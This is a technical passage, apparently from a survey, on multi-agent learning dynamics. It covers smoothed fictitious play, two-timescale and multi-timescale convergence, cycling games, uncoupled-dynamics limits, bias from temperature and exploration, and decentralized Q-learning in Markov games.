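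The pairwise structure is essential, because the zero-sum condition alone guarantees nothing once there are three players. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has only one action and receives minus the sum of the other two players' rewards, but the first two players still learn exactly as before.

In potential games, exact best responses raise the potential at a rate equal to the sum of the players' gains from deviating. The dynamics therefore approach the set of Nash equilibria.

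### Two games that cycle

Lloyd Shapley published a variant of rock-paper-scissors in 1964 to show that fictitious play can fail to converge. Each player scores a point when the opponent's action is one higher than their own, with 1 counting as one higher than 3:

| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 | Player 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
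| Player 1 plays 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the players take turns switching to a best reply, play runs from (1, 2) to (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2) and back to (1, 2). The only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random, which earns each of them 1/3 per play on average. Both would earn more, an average of 1/2, by spending equal time in each of the six cells of the cycle, because one player scores in every cell.

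The temperature determines whether the uniform strategies are stable under softmax. Suppose player 2 becomes slightly more likely to play 2. Player 1's response then becomes more likely to play 1, by 1/(3τ) times as much. Let κ = 1/(3τ), and let x and y be the two players' deviations from uniform. Then

x' = κPy − x, y' = κPx − y,

where P shifts every action by one place. On deviations that sum to zero, P acts as a rotation by 120 degrees. The eigenvalues of the joint system are −1 ± κe^{±2πi/3}, with a largest real part of κ/2 − 1. The equilibrium is therefore stable for τ above 1/6 and unstable below it. According to Leslie and Collins, S. Cowan showed in 1992 that an attracting cycle exists at small τ.

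James Jordan's three-player matching pennies, from 1993, is simpler still. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. The rewards of players 1, 2 and 3, in that order, are:

| | 2 plays H, 3 plays H | 2 plays T, 3 plays H | 2 plays H, 3 plays T | 2 plays T, 3 plays T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plays H | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
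| 1 plays T | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Starting from HHH, player 3 switches to T, then player 2, then player 1. At TTT, player 3 switches back to H, and the others follow in the same order. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses H and T with equal probability. With softmax, the largest real part of the eigenvalues of the dynamics linearized at this equilibrium is 1/(4τ) − 1, so the equilibrium is unstable for τ below 1/4. Benaïm and Hirsch proved that for some values of the smoothing parameter, a periodic orbit attracts nearby solutions. In Leslie's simulation of the payoff-based algorithm at τ = 0.1, the strategies kept cycling.

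### Noise at an unstable equilibrium

Robin Pemantle proved that a single noisy recursion has zero probability of converging to an unstable point, provided that the noise pushes it in every direction with at least some minimum average strength. The theorem implies that smooth fictitious play, in which beliefs move towards randomly drawn actions, converges to a linearly unstable equilibrium with probability zero.

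The payoff-based algorithm doesn't satisfy Pemantle's condition, because its strategy step has no noise of its own. Noise reaches the strategies only through errors in the values, which shrink as the fast steps do. Leslie and Collins could therefore prove only the weaker result that the probability of convergence to the equilibrium is less than one, because the strategies have a positive chance of being drawn into an attracting cycle.

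Leslie expects the true probability to be zero, and a rough calculation supports this. Errors in the values are of order √μ_k, but each one pushes the strategy in the same direction for about 1/μ_k plays. Over one unit of slow time, their combined effect on the strategy is of order √λ_k, the same as for noise added directly to the strategy step. Leslie notes that players could meet Pemantle's condition by moving their strategies towards a randomly drawn action instead of the whole smoothed best response. This would settle the theoretical question, but Leslie doubts that it would improve convergence.

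### A different rate for each player

Leslie and Collins' remedy is to give each player i its own strategy step size λ_k^i, with λ_k^i/λ_k^j → 0 whenever i < j, so that player 1 changes its strategy most slowly and player N most quickly. Every player still updates its values faster than its strategy.

The analysis needs a theorem for several timescales. Suppose that recursions x^1, …, x^N have drifts F^1, …, F^N and steps separated in this way, and that each satisfies the usual conditions on smoothness, boundedness, steps and noise. For every j from 2 to N, hold the slower variables x^1, …, x^{j−1} fixed and place the faster ones at their rest points. The equation for x^j must then have a single rest point that attracts all solutions and is a Lipschitz function of the slower variables. Under these conditions, x^2, …, x^N track a function Ξ(x^1) with probability one, and x^1 follows

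x' = F^1(x, Ξ(x)).

With two players the condition always holds. If π_1 is fixed, player 2's strategy follows π_2' = β_2(π_1) − π_2, which goes straight to β_2(π_1). Substituting this into player 1's equation gives

π_1' = β_1(β_2(π_1)) − π_1.

When player 2 responds as well as it can, player 1's smoothed reward is a function of π_1 alone. Leslie and Collins showed that in zero-sum games this function increases along solutions of the equation. A similar function increases in two-player partnership games.

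Solutions of the new equation also converge in Shapley's game. Near the uniform strategies, two successive responses rotate player 1's deviation by 240 degrees and multiply its size by κ². The real part of each eigenvalue is therefore −1 − κ²/2, which is negative at every temperature. To rule out cycles further away, Leslie and Collins calculated the divergence of the flow, the rate at which it expands or contracts small areas. Player 1's strategy has only two free probabilities, so the flow is planar, and with softmax its divergence is at most −2 everywhere. The flow would carry the area inside a cycle onto itself, which is impossible because the flow shrinks every area. Solutions therefore converge to the only rest point, the Nash distribution.

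In Jordan's game the slow equation is

π_1' = β_1(β_2(β_3(π_1))) − π_1.

If player 1 plays H with probability above 1/2, player 3's response puts less than 1/2 on H. Player 2 copies player 3, and player 1's response copies player 2, so player 1's probability of H falls. If it is below 1/2, it rises. Because this single probability always moves towards 1/2, it cannot cycle. Leslie and Collins prove this for any number of players arranged in such a circle, provided that the players' smoothing treats actions alike. The result holds for any order of the learning rates.

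In Leslie's simulation of Jordan's game, again at τ = 0.1, the strategy steps were (k + 100) raised to −1, −0.8 and −0.6 for players 1, 2 and 3. The strategies converged slowly, and player 3's continued to fluctuate noticeably. Linearising the equation shows that, even with exact reward estimates, the equilibrium becomes stable only when each player adjusts about ten times as fast as the next slower one, which takes about 100,000 plays with these steps. Lag in the estimates delays stability further. The value steps used the exponent −0.55, so after a million plays they were still only twice as large as player 3's strategy steps.

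### Where unequal rates fall short

In partnership games with three or more players, the theorem's condition can fail. Suppose all three players earn 1 when players 2 and 3 choose the same action and 0 otherwise. With player 1's strategy fixed, players 2 and 3 face a coordination game. Under softmax with τ below 1/2, this game has three Nash distributions, two of which are stable. Players 2 and 3, the faster learners, therefore have no single point to settle at, so the theorem does not determine the behavior of player 1's strategy.

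The difficulty may be only in the proof. If each player i moves at its own positive speed c_i, the function U still rises at a rate of at least Σ c_i G_i. The strategies therefore converge for any fixed ratio of speeds if the game has finitely many Nash distributions. This argument does not cover ratios that tend to zero.

Leslie gives a partial test of the condition, using a graph with an arrow from player i to player j whenever i's action affects j's reward. If removing the slowest player leaves no loops, the condition holds. It therefore holds for players in a circle. It also holds for a star, in which everyone interacts only with a central player, if the central player is the slowest.

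Leslie and Collins point out that players can get unequal rates without communicating if each draws its exponent at random from a continuous distribution between 1/2 and 1, since the exponents then differ with probability one. Some implicit coordination remains, because players who may not know that they are in a game must still adopt a common procedure. Two draws may also be very close. In Shapley's game at τ = 0.1, even with exact estimates, the faster player must adjust about 12 times as fast as the slower one. If the exponents are drawn uniformly, there is a 36 per cent chance that they differ by less than 0.1, in which case reaching that ratio takes more than 60 billion plays.

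Random draws may also put the players in the wrong order. In one of Leslie's examples, players 1 and 3 score only if both match player 2, and player 2 scores by differing from player 1. The condition holds if player 1 or player 3 is the slowest, but fails if player 2 is, because players 1 and 3 then face a coordination game. With independent draws from the same distribution, player 2 is the slowest a third of the time.

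Leslie and Collins found no convergence theorem for all two-player games, and none is possible for a fixed low temperature. A counterexample is a game in which both players have the same five actions, arranged in a circle. Player 1 scores by matching player 2, and player 2 scores by playing one place above player 1. The only equilibrium is uniform play. One player's response followed by the other's rotates some deviations from uniform play by 72 degrees. With softmax responses, the equilibrium is unstable when the temperature τ is below about 0.11, whichever player is slower.

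### What uncoupled learning cannot do

This failure reflects a general limit on uncoupled dynamics, in which no player's rule depends on the other players' payoff functions. Payoff-based learning is always uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled dynamics are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one such equilibrium. Their theorem covers deterministic dynamics in which, for a given game, changes in the strategies depend only on the current strategies.

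Jordan's game helps to explain why. Player 1's equilibrium probability makes player 3 indifferent, so it depends only on player 3's payoffs. A small change in those payoffs might move it from 0.50 to 0.51 while the other two equilibrium strategies stay at 1/2. Player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so when the others play 1/2, it must leave player 1 at rest at every probability from 0.50 to 0.51. Near the equilibrium, player 1's own strategy therefore has no effect on the direction in which it moves, and the same is true of the other players. This means that the matrix of the linearised dynamics has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, so the equilibrium cannot be exponentially stable.

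This argument does not apply to smoothed best responses, because the term −π_i puts −1 on the diagonal. But the players then settle at a Nash distribution instead of a Nash equilibrium. The two coincide in Jordan's game because the game is symmetric, but they generally differ in the slightly altered games that the argument uses.

In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled search procedures can succeed despite the restriction if players experiment at random and remember some past play. If a game has pure equilibria, remembering the last two periods is enough for play to converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium.

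### Adding memory to the dynamics

In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2026, first posted in 2025), Toonsi and Shamma study deterministic players with memory. Each player observes the expected payoffs of all its own actions and keeps extra variables that process them. In their main construction, a filter subtracts a running average from the payoffs, leaving a signal that goes to zero once the payoffs settle. A linear system turns this signal into a correction, which the player adds to its payoffs before applying the replicator equation.

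If a finite game has a completely mixed equilibrium, where every action has positive probability, and the equilibrium satisfies a regularity assumption, then some dynamics of this kind provably make it locally exponentially stable. The equilibria of Shapley's and Jordan's games satisfy this assumption. The same dynamics work for all sufficiently similar games. But the players must start near the equilibrium, and someone has to design the correction to suit the game.

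Toonsi and Shamma also prove that, under mild assumptions, no uncoupled dynamics can be exponentially stable at the mixed equilibria of all games. They construct two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and the same mixed equilibrium. In one game the players' rewards depend on each other in a circle, and in the other the players form two pairs. The linearised dynamics of the two games differ only by an odd number of column swaps, so their determinants have opposite signs. Stability in both games would require both determinants to be positive.

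Some equilibria also require learning rules that perform badly in other settings. In a two-player coordination game, stabilising the mixed equilibrium with higher-order replicator dynamics requires a correction that is unstable on its own. In Toonsi and Shamma's example, player 1's rule helps stabilise the equilibrium, but when the two actions have constant payoffs of 1 and 0, it eventually leads player 1 to choose the action with payoff 0. Mixed equilibria of zero-sum polymatrix games do not require such a correction when the players use a form of gradient dynamics.

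Toonsi and Shamma extend the positive result to players who observe only their realised rewards. For suitable corrections and small enough steps, the strategies converge to the mixed equilibrium with positive probability, though not necessarily with probability one.

### Which mixed equilibria smoothed best responses can learn

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) examines which equilibria the ordinary smoothed best response can reach. The players know their expected rewards exactly, with no reward noise. At every step, they all move a fixed fraction η of the way towards their smoothed best responses.

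The uniform stability criterion uses the matrix J, which describes how each player's payoff slopes change with the others' strategies. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if all eigenvalues of H^{−1}J are purely imaginary for every positive-definite matrix H that has one block per player and zeros elsewhere. Different choices of H correspond to different smoothing functions. Mixed equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are uniformly stable, but those of Shapley's and Jordan's games are not.

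So and Ma prove three things about completely mixed equilibria:

- If the equilibrium is unique and J passes the test throughout a neighbourhood of it, then for every smoothing function and every temperature low enough for the smoothed equilibrium to lie in that neighbourhood, a small enough η makes play converge from nearby starting points. The permitted η shrinks like τ², and the resulting rate of convergence to the Nash equilibrium is of order T^{−1/2} after T steps.
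- If J fails the test at the equilibrium, then for some choice of smoothing functions the smoothed equilibria near it are unstable at all low temperatures, whatever the value of η.
- If J passes the test throughout a neighbourhood, no small joint change of strategy can make every player strictly better off, ignoring any part of a player's reward that its own strategy cannot affect.

The negative result covers only some smoothing functions. It also assumes that all players learn at the same rate, so it does not contradict Leslie and Collins' proof that learning at unequal rates converges in Shapley's game.

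Shapley's game fits the link to the players' welfare, since its equilibrium is unstable at low temperatures and both players can get more than 1/3 at the same time. The converse is false, because an equilibrium can fail the test and still be optimal in this sense, although So and Ma's introduction states otherwise. Jordan's game is a counterexample. Let d_i be the amount by which player i's probability of H exceeds 1/2. The three players' gains over the equilibrium are 2d_1d_2, 2d_2d_3 and −2d_1d_3. If the first two are positive, all the d_i have the same sign and player 3 loses. So no joint change of independent strategies can benefit all three players, yet the equilibrium fails the test and is unstable under softmax at low temperatures.

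## How close to equilibrium the learning gets

Even in games where the slow equation converges, most theorems guarantee only that play ends up near an equilibrium. Smoothing and deliberate exploration make players use inferior actions, and constant step sizes leave noise in the estimates no matter how long play lasts.

### The bias from temperature

Suppose that player i has n actions and smooths with entropy, which is 0 for a pure strategy and log n for the uniform one. At a Nash distribution π, player i's strategy maximises expected reward plus τ times entropy. For any other strategy π̃_i, therefore,

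r_i(π̃_i, π_{-i}) + τ v_i(π̃_i) ≤ r_i(π) + τ v_i(π_i).

Moving the entropies to one side shows that the switch gains at most τ[v_i(π_i) − v_i(π̃_i)], which is at most τ log n. A Nash distribution is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = τ log n, where n is the largest number of actions any player has. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this bound that also covers strategies that are still changing. In a two-player zero-sum game with at most m actions each, the ordinary Nash gap is at most the regularised gap V plus 2τ log m. Learning can drive V to zero, which leaves a bound of 2τ log m.

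In the running example at τ = 0.5, the Nash distribution has p ≈ 0.449 and q ≈ 0.380, while both are 0.4 at equilibrium. Player 1 then expects 3q − 1 ≈ 0.139 from H and 1 − 2q ≈ 0.241 from T. By always playing T, player 1 would gain 0.102 on the 44.9 per cent of plays where they now choose H, or about 0.05 per play. Player 2 expects −0.347 from H and −0.102 from T, so by always playing T they would gain 0.246 on 38 per cent of plays, or about 0.09 per play. The bound on each player's gain per play is 0.5 · log 2 ≈ 0.35.

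The bound is loose because softmax rarely plays an action that is much worse than the alternative. With two actions whose values differ by d, softmax loses an average of d/(1 + e^{d/τ}) per play. This loss is largest when d is about 1.28τ, at about 0.28τ, or 0.14 at this temperature. At τ = 0.1, the two gains in the running example fall to about 0.015 and 0.017.

Symmetric matching pennies has no such bias. When both players mix evenly, each player's actions have equal values, so softmax also mixes evenly and the Nash distribution is the equilibrium at every temperature. The same holds for ordinary rock-paper-scissors and for Shapley's and Jordan's games. Simulations of these games can therefore test whether learning converges, but not how far smoothing moves the limit.

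Chen and colleagues tested a less symmetric game, rock-paper-scissors with one of player 1's zero payoffs replaced by a number N. For N above 3, the only equilibrium is (1/3, 2/3, 0) for player 1 and (0, 2/3, 1/3) for player 2. Each player has an action it should never use, but softmax always gives that action a positive probability. Over 100 runs of 2,000 plays, the average Nash gap settled at a higher level when the temperature was higher. The runs used constant step sizes, 0.5 for the values and 0.01 for the strategies, so the remaining gap includes some error from noise.

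### Forced exploration

A player who explores with probability δ and otherwise plays an exact best response b_i has, at a rest point, the strategy

π_i = (1 − δ) b_i + δ u,

where u is the uniform strategy. Expected reward is linear in the player's own strategy, so switching to b_i gains exactly δ[r_i(b_i, π_{-i}) − r_i(u, π_{-i})]. This is at most δ times the payoff range, the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs. Since u itself chooses a best action at least 1/n of the time, a factor of 1 − 1/n also applies.

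A player whose two actions always give rewards of 1 and 0 reaches this sharper bound, because exploration lowers its average reward by δ/2 per play. In the running example, exploration does not lower either player's reward at p = q = 2/5, because both players are indifferent there and their greedy choices can use any mixture. With δ = 0.1, each player plays H 40 per cent of the time overall if its greedy choices pick H about 38.9 per cent of the time. Exploration moves a rest point away from an equilibrium only if the equilibrium gives some action a probability below δ/n.

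This calculation describes rest points but doesn't show whether play approaches them. For zero-sum polymatrix games and potential games, Kara and Başar argue that the Lyapunov function for ordinary best responses keeps decreasing outside the set of ε-Nash equilibria if δ is small enough. Their argument shows that a suitable δ exists for every ε but doesn't give its size.

A change of variables gives an explicit bound on δ. Let x_i be the greedy part of player i's strategy, so that π_i = (1 − δ)x_i + δu. The δ-greedy dynamics then become x_i' = b_i − x_i. These are the exact best-response dynamics of an altered game, in which a uniform random action replaces each player's choice with probability δ, independently of the other players. The altered game is a zero-sum polymatrix game or a potential game if the original is, so the convergence proofs for exact best responses apply to it in those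 cases. Its equilibria are the rest points above, so any δ below ε divided by the payoff range is small enough.

For Kara and Başar's four-player rock-paper-scissors game, with δ = 0.1 and mean payoffs from −3 to 3, the sharper bound is 0.4 per play, but the actual bias is zero because the equilibrium is uniform. Their simulation is therefore good evidence about convergence speed, but it doesn't test how much bias exploration can cause. They expect games with many agents or actions to need a larger δ to converge in reasonable time, and a smaller δ to be enough for simple games.

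### Constant step sizes

Constant step sizes keep the estimates fluctuating, and because softmax is nonlinear, fluctuations in its input shift its average output. If the whole recursion were linear and its noise independent, the estimates would fluctuate around the right point, and a long average would remove the fluctuations.

In the running example, with value steps μ = 0.1 and player 2 near equilibrium, player 1's estimate of the advantage of H over T has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Suppose the true advantage is 0.1 and, for simplicity, the estimate is 0.5 half the time and −0.3 the other half. At τ = 0.1, softmax then plays H with probability 0.993 or 0.047, an average of 0.52, whereas an exact estimate would give 0.73. Player 1's strategy moves slowly enough to average these responses, so it drifts towards 0.52. Reducing the error requires a smaller μ, since a smaller strategy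 step λ only makes the strategy settle at 0.52 more smoothly.

Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026) prove in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* that this dependence on the fast step is general. When λ is at most μ^{3/2}, the average positions of both variables are off by an amount of order μ, and no better order is possible for the whole class of recursions they study. For linear recursions, Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024) found in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* that the variance of the slow variable depends only on its own step, although noise correlated over time still produces a bias proportional to both steps.

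Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, attribute the shift to the curvature of the average update multiplied by the size of the fluctuations, plus a contribution from correlation between the current values and the next observation. They cancel most of the shift by running the recursion twice, the second time with both step sizes halved, then doubling the second run's average and subtracting the first run's. This works because the leading part of the shift is proportional to the step sizes when their ratio is fixed.

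This correction would be awkward in a game, since all players would have to repeat the learning process with agreed steps. The proof also assumes that the algorithm does not influence the source of its noise, but in a game, players' strategies determine which rewards they see. Lamouri and colleagues allow for this influence.

### Cooling slowly enough

Shrinking the step sizes over time removes the error from noise but leaves the bias from the temperature τ. Players can also remove this bias by lowering τ during play, but those who learn from their own rewards must lower it very slowly.

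Suppose that a player's values always lie between −D and D. Softmax then gives each of n actions a probability of at least e^{−2D/τ}/n, a limit that falls exponentially as 1/τ grows. Individual Q-learning divides its step by this probability, so the step can be as large as nμ_k e^{2D/τ_k}. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, analyse a version of this algorithm for games with a changing state. They require that, for some ρ between 0 and 1 and some constant C, all late stages satisfy

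μ_k^ρ e^{4D/τ_k} ≤ C, with Σ μ_k^{2−ρ} < ∞.

The square of the enlarged step is then at most n²C μ_k^{2−ρ}, which has a finite sum, so the noise still averages out. With μ_k = k^{−a}, taking logarithms gives

τ_k ≥ 4D/(log C + aρ log k).

The temperature can therefore fall no faster than a constant divided by log k. Sayin and colleagues propose the schedule

τ_k = τ̄/(1 + τ̄ aρ log(k)/(4D)),

which starts at τ̄ and keeps μ_k^ρ e^{4D/τ_k} exactly constant. In a game with several states, k counts the visits to the current state.

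The running example has one state, and D = 2. With a = 0.9, ρ = 0.7 and τ̄ = 0.5, the temperature is 0.39 after a thousand plays, 0.32 after a million and 0.28 after a billion. If the strategies kept up with the moving Nash distribution, the larger of the two gains from deviating would fall from about 0.09 to 0.06 over the first million plays.

Sayin and colleagues tested the schedule on a game with five states and three actions, using the same a and ρ, with D = 2.5 and τ̄ = 0.07. The estimated values approached the equilibrium values. A million visits to a state lower its temperature only from 0.07 to 0.066, and halving the temperature would take about 10^98 visits. The simulation therefore supports learning at a low, nearly constant temperature, but leaves the effect of cooling untested.

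Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, add cooling to their two-timescale algorithm and set the temperature from the player's current values:

τ_k = (max Q_k − min Q_k)/(ρ log k).

Every action then has a softmax probability of at least k^{−ρ}/n. Because this algorithm does not divide its steps by these probabilities, the value estimates of rarely played actions can lag behind the changing strategies. With strategy steps λ_k = k^{−b} and value steps μ_k = k^{−a}, the lag λ_k/(μ_k π(a)) is at most of order k^{ρ−(b−a)}, so it vanishes if ρ < b − a, which is the condition they impose.

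With two actions, Leslie and Collins's formula gives the worse action a response probability of exactly 1/(1 + k^ρ), however small the difference in values. The rule is an exact best response with fading exploration, so it jumps whenever the ranking of the actions changes. They therefore use differential inclusions instead of Borkar's theorem. They prove that the strategies converge with probability one to the set of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, potential games, and generic two-player games where one player has only two actions.

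The test was a rescaled zero-sum game whose equilibrium is (2/3, 1/3) for one player and (1/3, 2/3) for the other, so a bias towards even mixing would have been visible. With ρ = 0.1, the strategies spiralled in towards the equilibrium over ten million plays. The response probability of the worse action was still 17 per cent at the end. As with δ-greedy play, this does no harm once it is below the smallest equilibrium probability, which is 1/3 here. The response probability falls below 1/3 after play 1,024.

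### Faster cooling when payoffs are known

Players who know their payoffs and see the others' actions don't need to keep testing bad actions, so the exponential limit no longer matters. Leslie and Collins show that fictitious play with smoothed responses converges in the same classes of games however fast the temperature goes to zero.

A player who wants protection against arbitrary opponents has to be more careful about how fast the temperature τ_k falls. In *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, Faure and Benaïm (2011) study regret, which is the average reward the best fixed action would have earned minus the average reward the player earned. They prove that regret is at most zero in the limit against any opponent if 1/τ_k grows no faster than k^ν for some ν below 1. This condition still allows far faster cooling than a logarithmic schedule.

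They also show that the inverse temperature grows too fast if 1/τ_k = k. In matching pennies, player 1 earns 1 for a match. If the opponent alternates between heads and tails, the difference between player 1's beliefs about the two sides shrinks like 1/k, but the inverse temperature grows like k, so the response never approaches an even mix. With initial beliefs of 1/3 and 2/3, player 1 matches with probability about 0.42 on odd plays and 0.34 on even ones. Either fixed action would earn an average of 0.5 per play, so the average regret stays at about 0.12.

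### The price of a smaller neighbourhood

Temperature and exploration both trade accuracy at the limit against speed of estimation, but on very different terms. Suppose that player 1 in the running example wants its possible gain at a rest point to be at most ε, and must keep trying an action that currently earns 3 less than the other, as T does when player 2 always plays H. The sharper two-action bounds give:

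| Target ε | Softmax alone tries the action | δ-greedy play tries the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | once in about 4,250 plays | once in 30 plays |
| 0.01 | once in about 10^36 plays | once in 300 plays |

Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two, responding with (1 − δ) times the softmax strategy plus δ times the uniform one. At a rest point, the possible gain is at most (1 − δ)τ log n plus δ times the payoff range. They set δ = τ, which keeps this bound proportional to τ and gives every action a response probability of at least τ/n. The number of plays needed then grows as a power of 1/ε instead of exponentially.

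Lower temperatures also make play more sensitive to errors in the estimates, and in some games they bring no benefit. For example, the Nash distribution of Shapley's game is already the exact equilibrium at τ = 0.2, where it is stable, and lowering τ below 1/6 only makes it unstable.

### What converges

Theorems about convergence to equilibrium may refer to players' current strategies, averages of their past strategies, the frequencies of their past actions, or their estimated values. If current strategies converge, their averages do too, but Leslie and Collins point out that averages can also converge while the strategies cycle around an equilibrium.

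Frequencies also don't measure how the players' actions are correlated. If both players in the running example choose H on the same 40 per cent of plays and T on the rest, each player's frequencies match the equilibrium. But player 1 earns 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 1 = 1.4 per play instead of the equilibrium payoff of 0.2.

Values can converge even when strategies do not. *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* (2022) proves this for games with a changing state in which all players receive the same reward. Action frequencies may move among several smoothed equilibria forever, but these equilibria all share the same future payoffs, so the expected payoffs still converge.

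| Result | What converges | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie and Collins, fixed τ | Current strategies and action values | A Nash distribution |
| Leslie and Collins, with cooling | Current strategies | The set of Nash equilibria |
| Chen and colleagues, shrinking steps, fixed τ | Expected regularised gap of current strategies | Zero |
| Sayin and colleagues, τ → 0 | Values and weighted averages of strategies | Equilibrium values and strategies |
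| Kara and Başar, fixed δ | Action frequencies | The set of ε-Nash equilibria |

If the temperature in Sayin and colleagues' algorithm stops at a positive level, their theorem guarantees only that the players' averaged strategies converge to a neighbourhood of equilibrium. The size of that neighbourhood is proportional to the final temperature and also depends on how much players value future rewards. The averages give more weight to recent play: with step sizes of k^(−0.9), most of the weight after a million visits to a state is on roughly the last 250,000. The theorem does not cover players' current strategies, so a player who relies on it for near-equilibrium play should use the averaged strategy.

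## Markov games: fast estimates within a state, slow long-run values

In a Markov game, or stochastic game, the players' actions affect both their rewards and the game they play next. An action that earns a high reward now may lead to a state where the player does badly, so players must also estimate the long-run value of each state. Algorithms usually update these estimates on the slowest timescale.

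### The matrix game in each state

A discounted Markov game has a finite set of states. In state s the players choose a joint action a, player i receives a reward with mean r_i(s, a), and the game moves to state s' with probability p(s' | s, a). The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes a reward k stages ahead worth γ^k times as much as the same reward now. A stationary strategy assigns a mixed strategy π_i(s) to each state. The value of state s to player i is its expected discounted reward from there on:

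v_i(s) = E[Σ_k γ^k r_i(s_k, a_k) | s_0 = s].

At an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can raise this sum by more than ε by changing its own strategy. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that a stationary equilibrium always exists.

Each state contains an ordinary matrix game, whose payoffs include the future:

Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) v_i(s').

Suppose the players play the running example in state A. If both choose H, the game moves to state B, and otherwise it stays in A. In B the players have no choices. Player 1 loses two points to player 2, and the game returns to A. With γ = 1/2, the equilibrium value to player 1 is 0 in A and −2 in B. The payoff at HH, including the discounted value of the next state, is therefore 2 + (1/2)(−2) = 1 instead of 2, and the other three payoffs stay at −1, −1 and 1. The matrix game in A is now matching pennies, so both players choose H with probability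 1/2 instead of 2/5.

The matrix game also changes when the strategies do. If both players always chose T in A, then A would be worth 2 to player 1 and B would be worth −1. The payoffs at HH, HT, TH and TT would become 1.5, 0, 0 and 2, and the equilibrium probability of H would be 4/7. A learner therefore has to adapt to changes in both the opponent's strategy and the payoffs of the matrix game.

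In 1953, Lloyd Shapley showed how to find the values of two-player zero-sum games. The quantity val Q_i(s) is the most player i can guarantee itself on average in the matrix game at s. Shapley's method starts from any guess at the values, computes val Q_i(s) for every state, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. In the example, starting from zero, the estimates for A after one, two and three rounds are 0.2, 0.074 and 0.040, and those for B are −2, −1.9 and −1.963. The method converges because it is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most d, the payoffs they imply differ by at most γd, and so do the guaranteed amounts.

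Shapley's calculation requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities. It also makes each player assume the worst about the opponent, even if the opponent is playing badly.

### Decentralized Q-learning

The algorithm of Sayin and colleagues needs only a player's own rewards and the current state. Each player keeps an action value q(s, a) for each of its own actions in each state, and a value v(s) for each state. On the c-th visit to state s, every player does the following:

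1. It draws an action a from π, the smoothed best response to the values q(s, ·).
2. It receives a reward R and sees the next state s'.
3. It updates the action value, dividing the step by the action's probability as in individual Q-learning:
q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + min{1, μ_c/π(a)} [R + γ v(s') − q(s, a)].
4. It moves the state value towards the average of the action values it held in step 1:
v(s) ← v(s) + λ_c [Σ_b π(b) q(s, b) − v(s)].

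Suppose player 1 is in A with both action values at 0, v(A) = 0, v(B) = −1 and τ = 0.5. Player 1 plays H and receives 1.6, and the game moves to B. The target for H is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. With μ_c = 0.3, the step is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the value of H rises to 0.66, while v(A) stays at 0. On the next visit to A, player 1 plays H with probability 0.79, and its average action value is 0.52. With λ_c = 0.05, this raises v(A) to only 0.026.

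In Markov games, the slow variable is the long-run value of a state, not the strategy as in the two-timescale algorithm for repeated games. The strategy here is a function of the fast action values and changes as quickly as they do. Ordinary Q-learning has no separate state values and estimates future rewards from the next state's current action values, so the matrix game at each state changes as fast as the strategies. Sayin and colleagues point out that independent learners of this kind can easily diverge.

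### With the state values frozen

The convergence proof begins by treating the state values as fixed. In each state the action values then follow

q_i' = Q_i β_{-i} − q_i,

where β_i is player i's smoothed best response to its own values q_i, and Q_i β_{-i} lists the expected payoffs of player i's actions against the opponent's response. This is the equation for individual Q-learning in a repeated game with payoffs Q_i. If that game were zero-sum, the earlier convergence result would apply.

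Because the players estimate state values separately, the matrix game may no longer be zero-sum, and learning can then cycle. For example, suppose both players have v(A) = 0, but player 1 has v(B) = −2 and player 2 has v(B) = 1. Their payoffs at HH then sum to −0.5. Earlier work by O. J. Vrieze and S. H. Tijs (1982) and by Leslie, Steven Perkins and Zibo Xu (2020) avoided this problem by giving both players a common estimate.

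Sayin and colleagues instead bound the effect of the mismatch. Let Δ be the largest absolute value of Q_1 + Q_2 over joint actions in the state, n_1 and n_2 the numbers of actions, and ent(π) the entropy of a strategy. Define

W = Σ_i max_π [π · q_i + τ ent(π)],

the sum of the players' best smoothed payoffs according to their own estimates. As in the proof for zero-sum repeated games, only the movement of the values q_i matters, so

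W' = Σ_i β_i · Q_i β_{-i} − Σ_i β_i · q_i.

The first sum is an average of Q_1 + Q_2, so it is at most Δ. Adding and subtracting the entropy terms gives

W' ≤ −W + ζ, with ζ = Δ + τ log(n_1 n_2).

For any constant κ > 1, W therefore falls below κζ and stays there. This means that two players with nearly opposed interests cannot both remain optimistic about the game for long.

The proof also tracks the players' average strategies. As in the repeated game, the gap between a player's action values and its payoffs against the opponent's average strategy closes over time. The full Lyapunov function is max(W − κζ, 0) plus the squares of these gaps. It shows that play enters a set in which the players' estimated payoffs nearly cancel. Borkar's theorem doesn't apply directly because the function doesn't identify a single rest point.

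### The slow update as an approximate contraction

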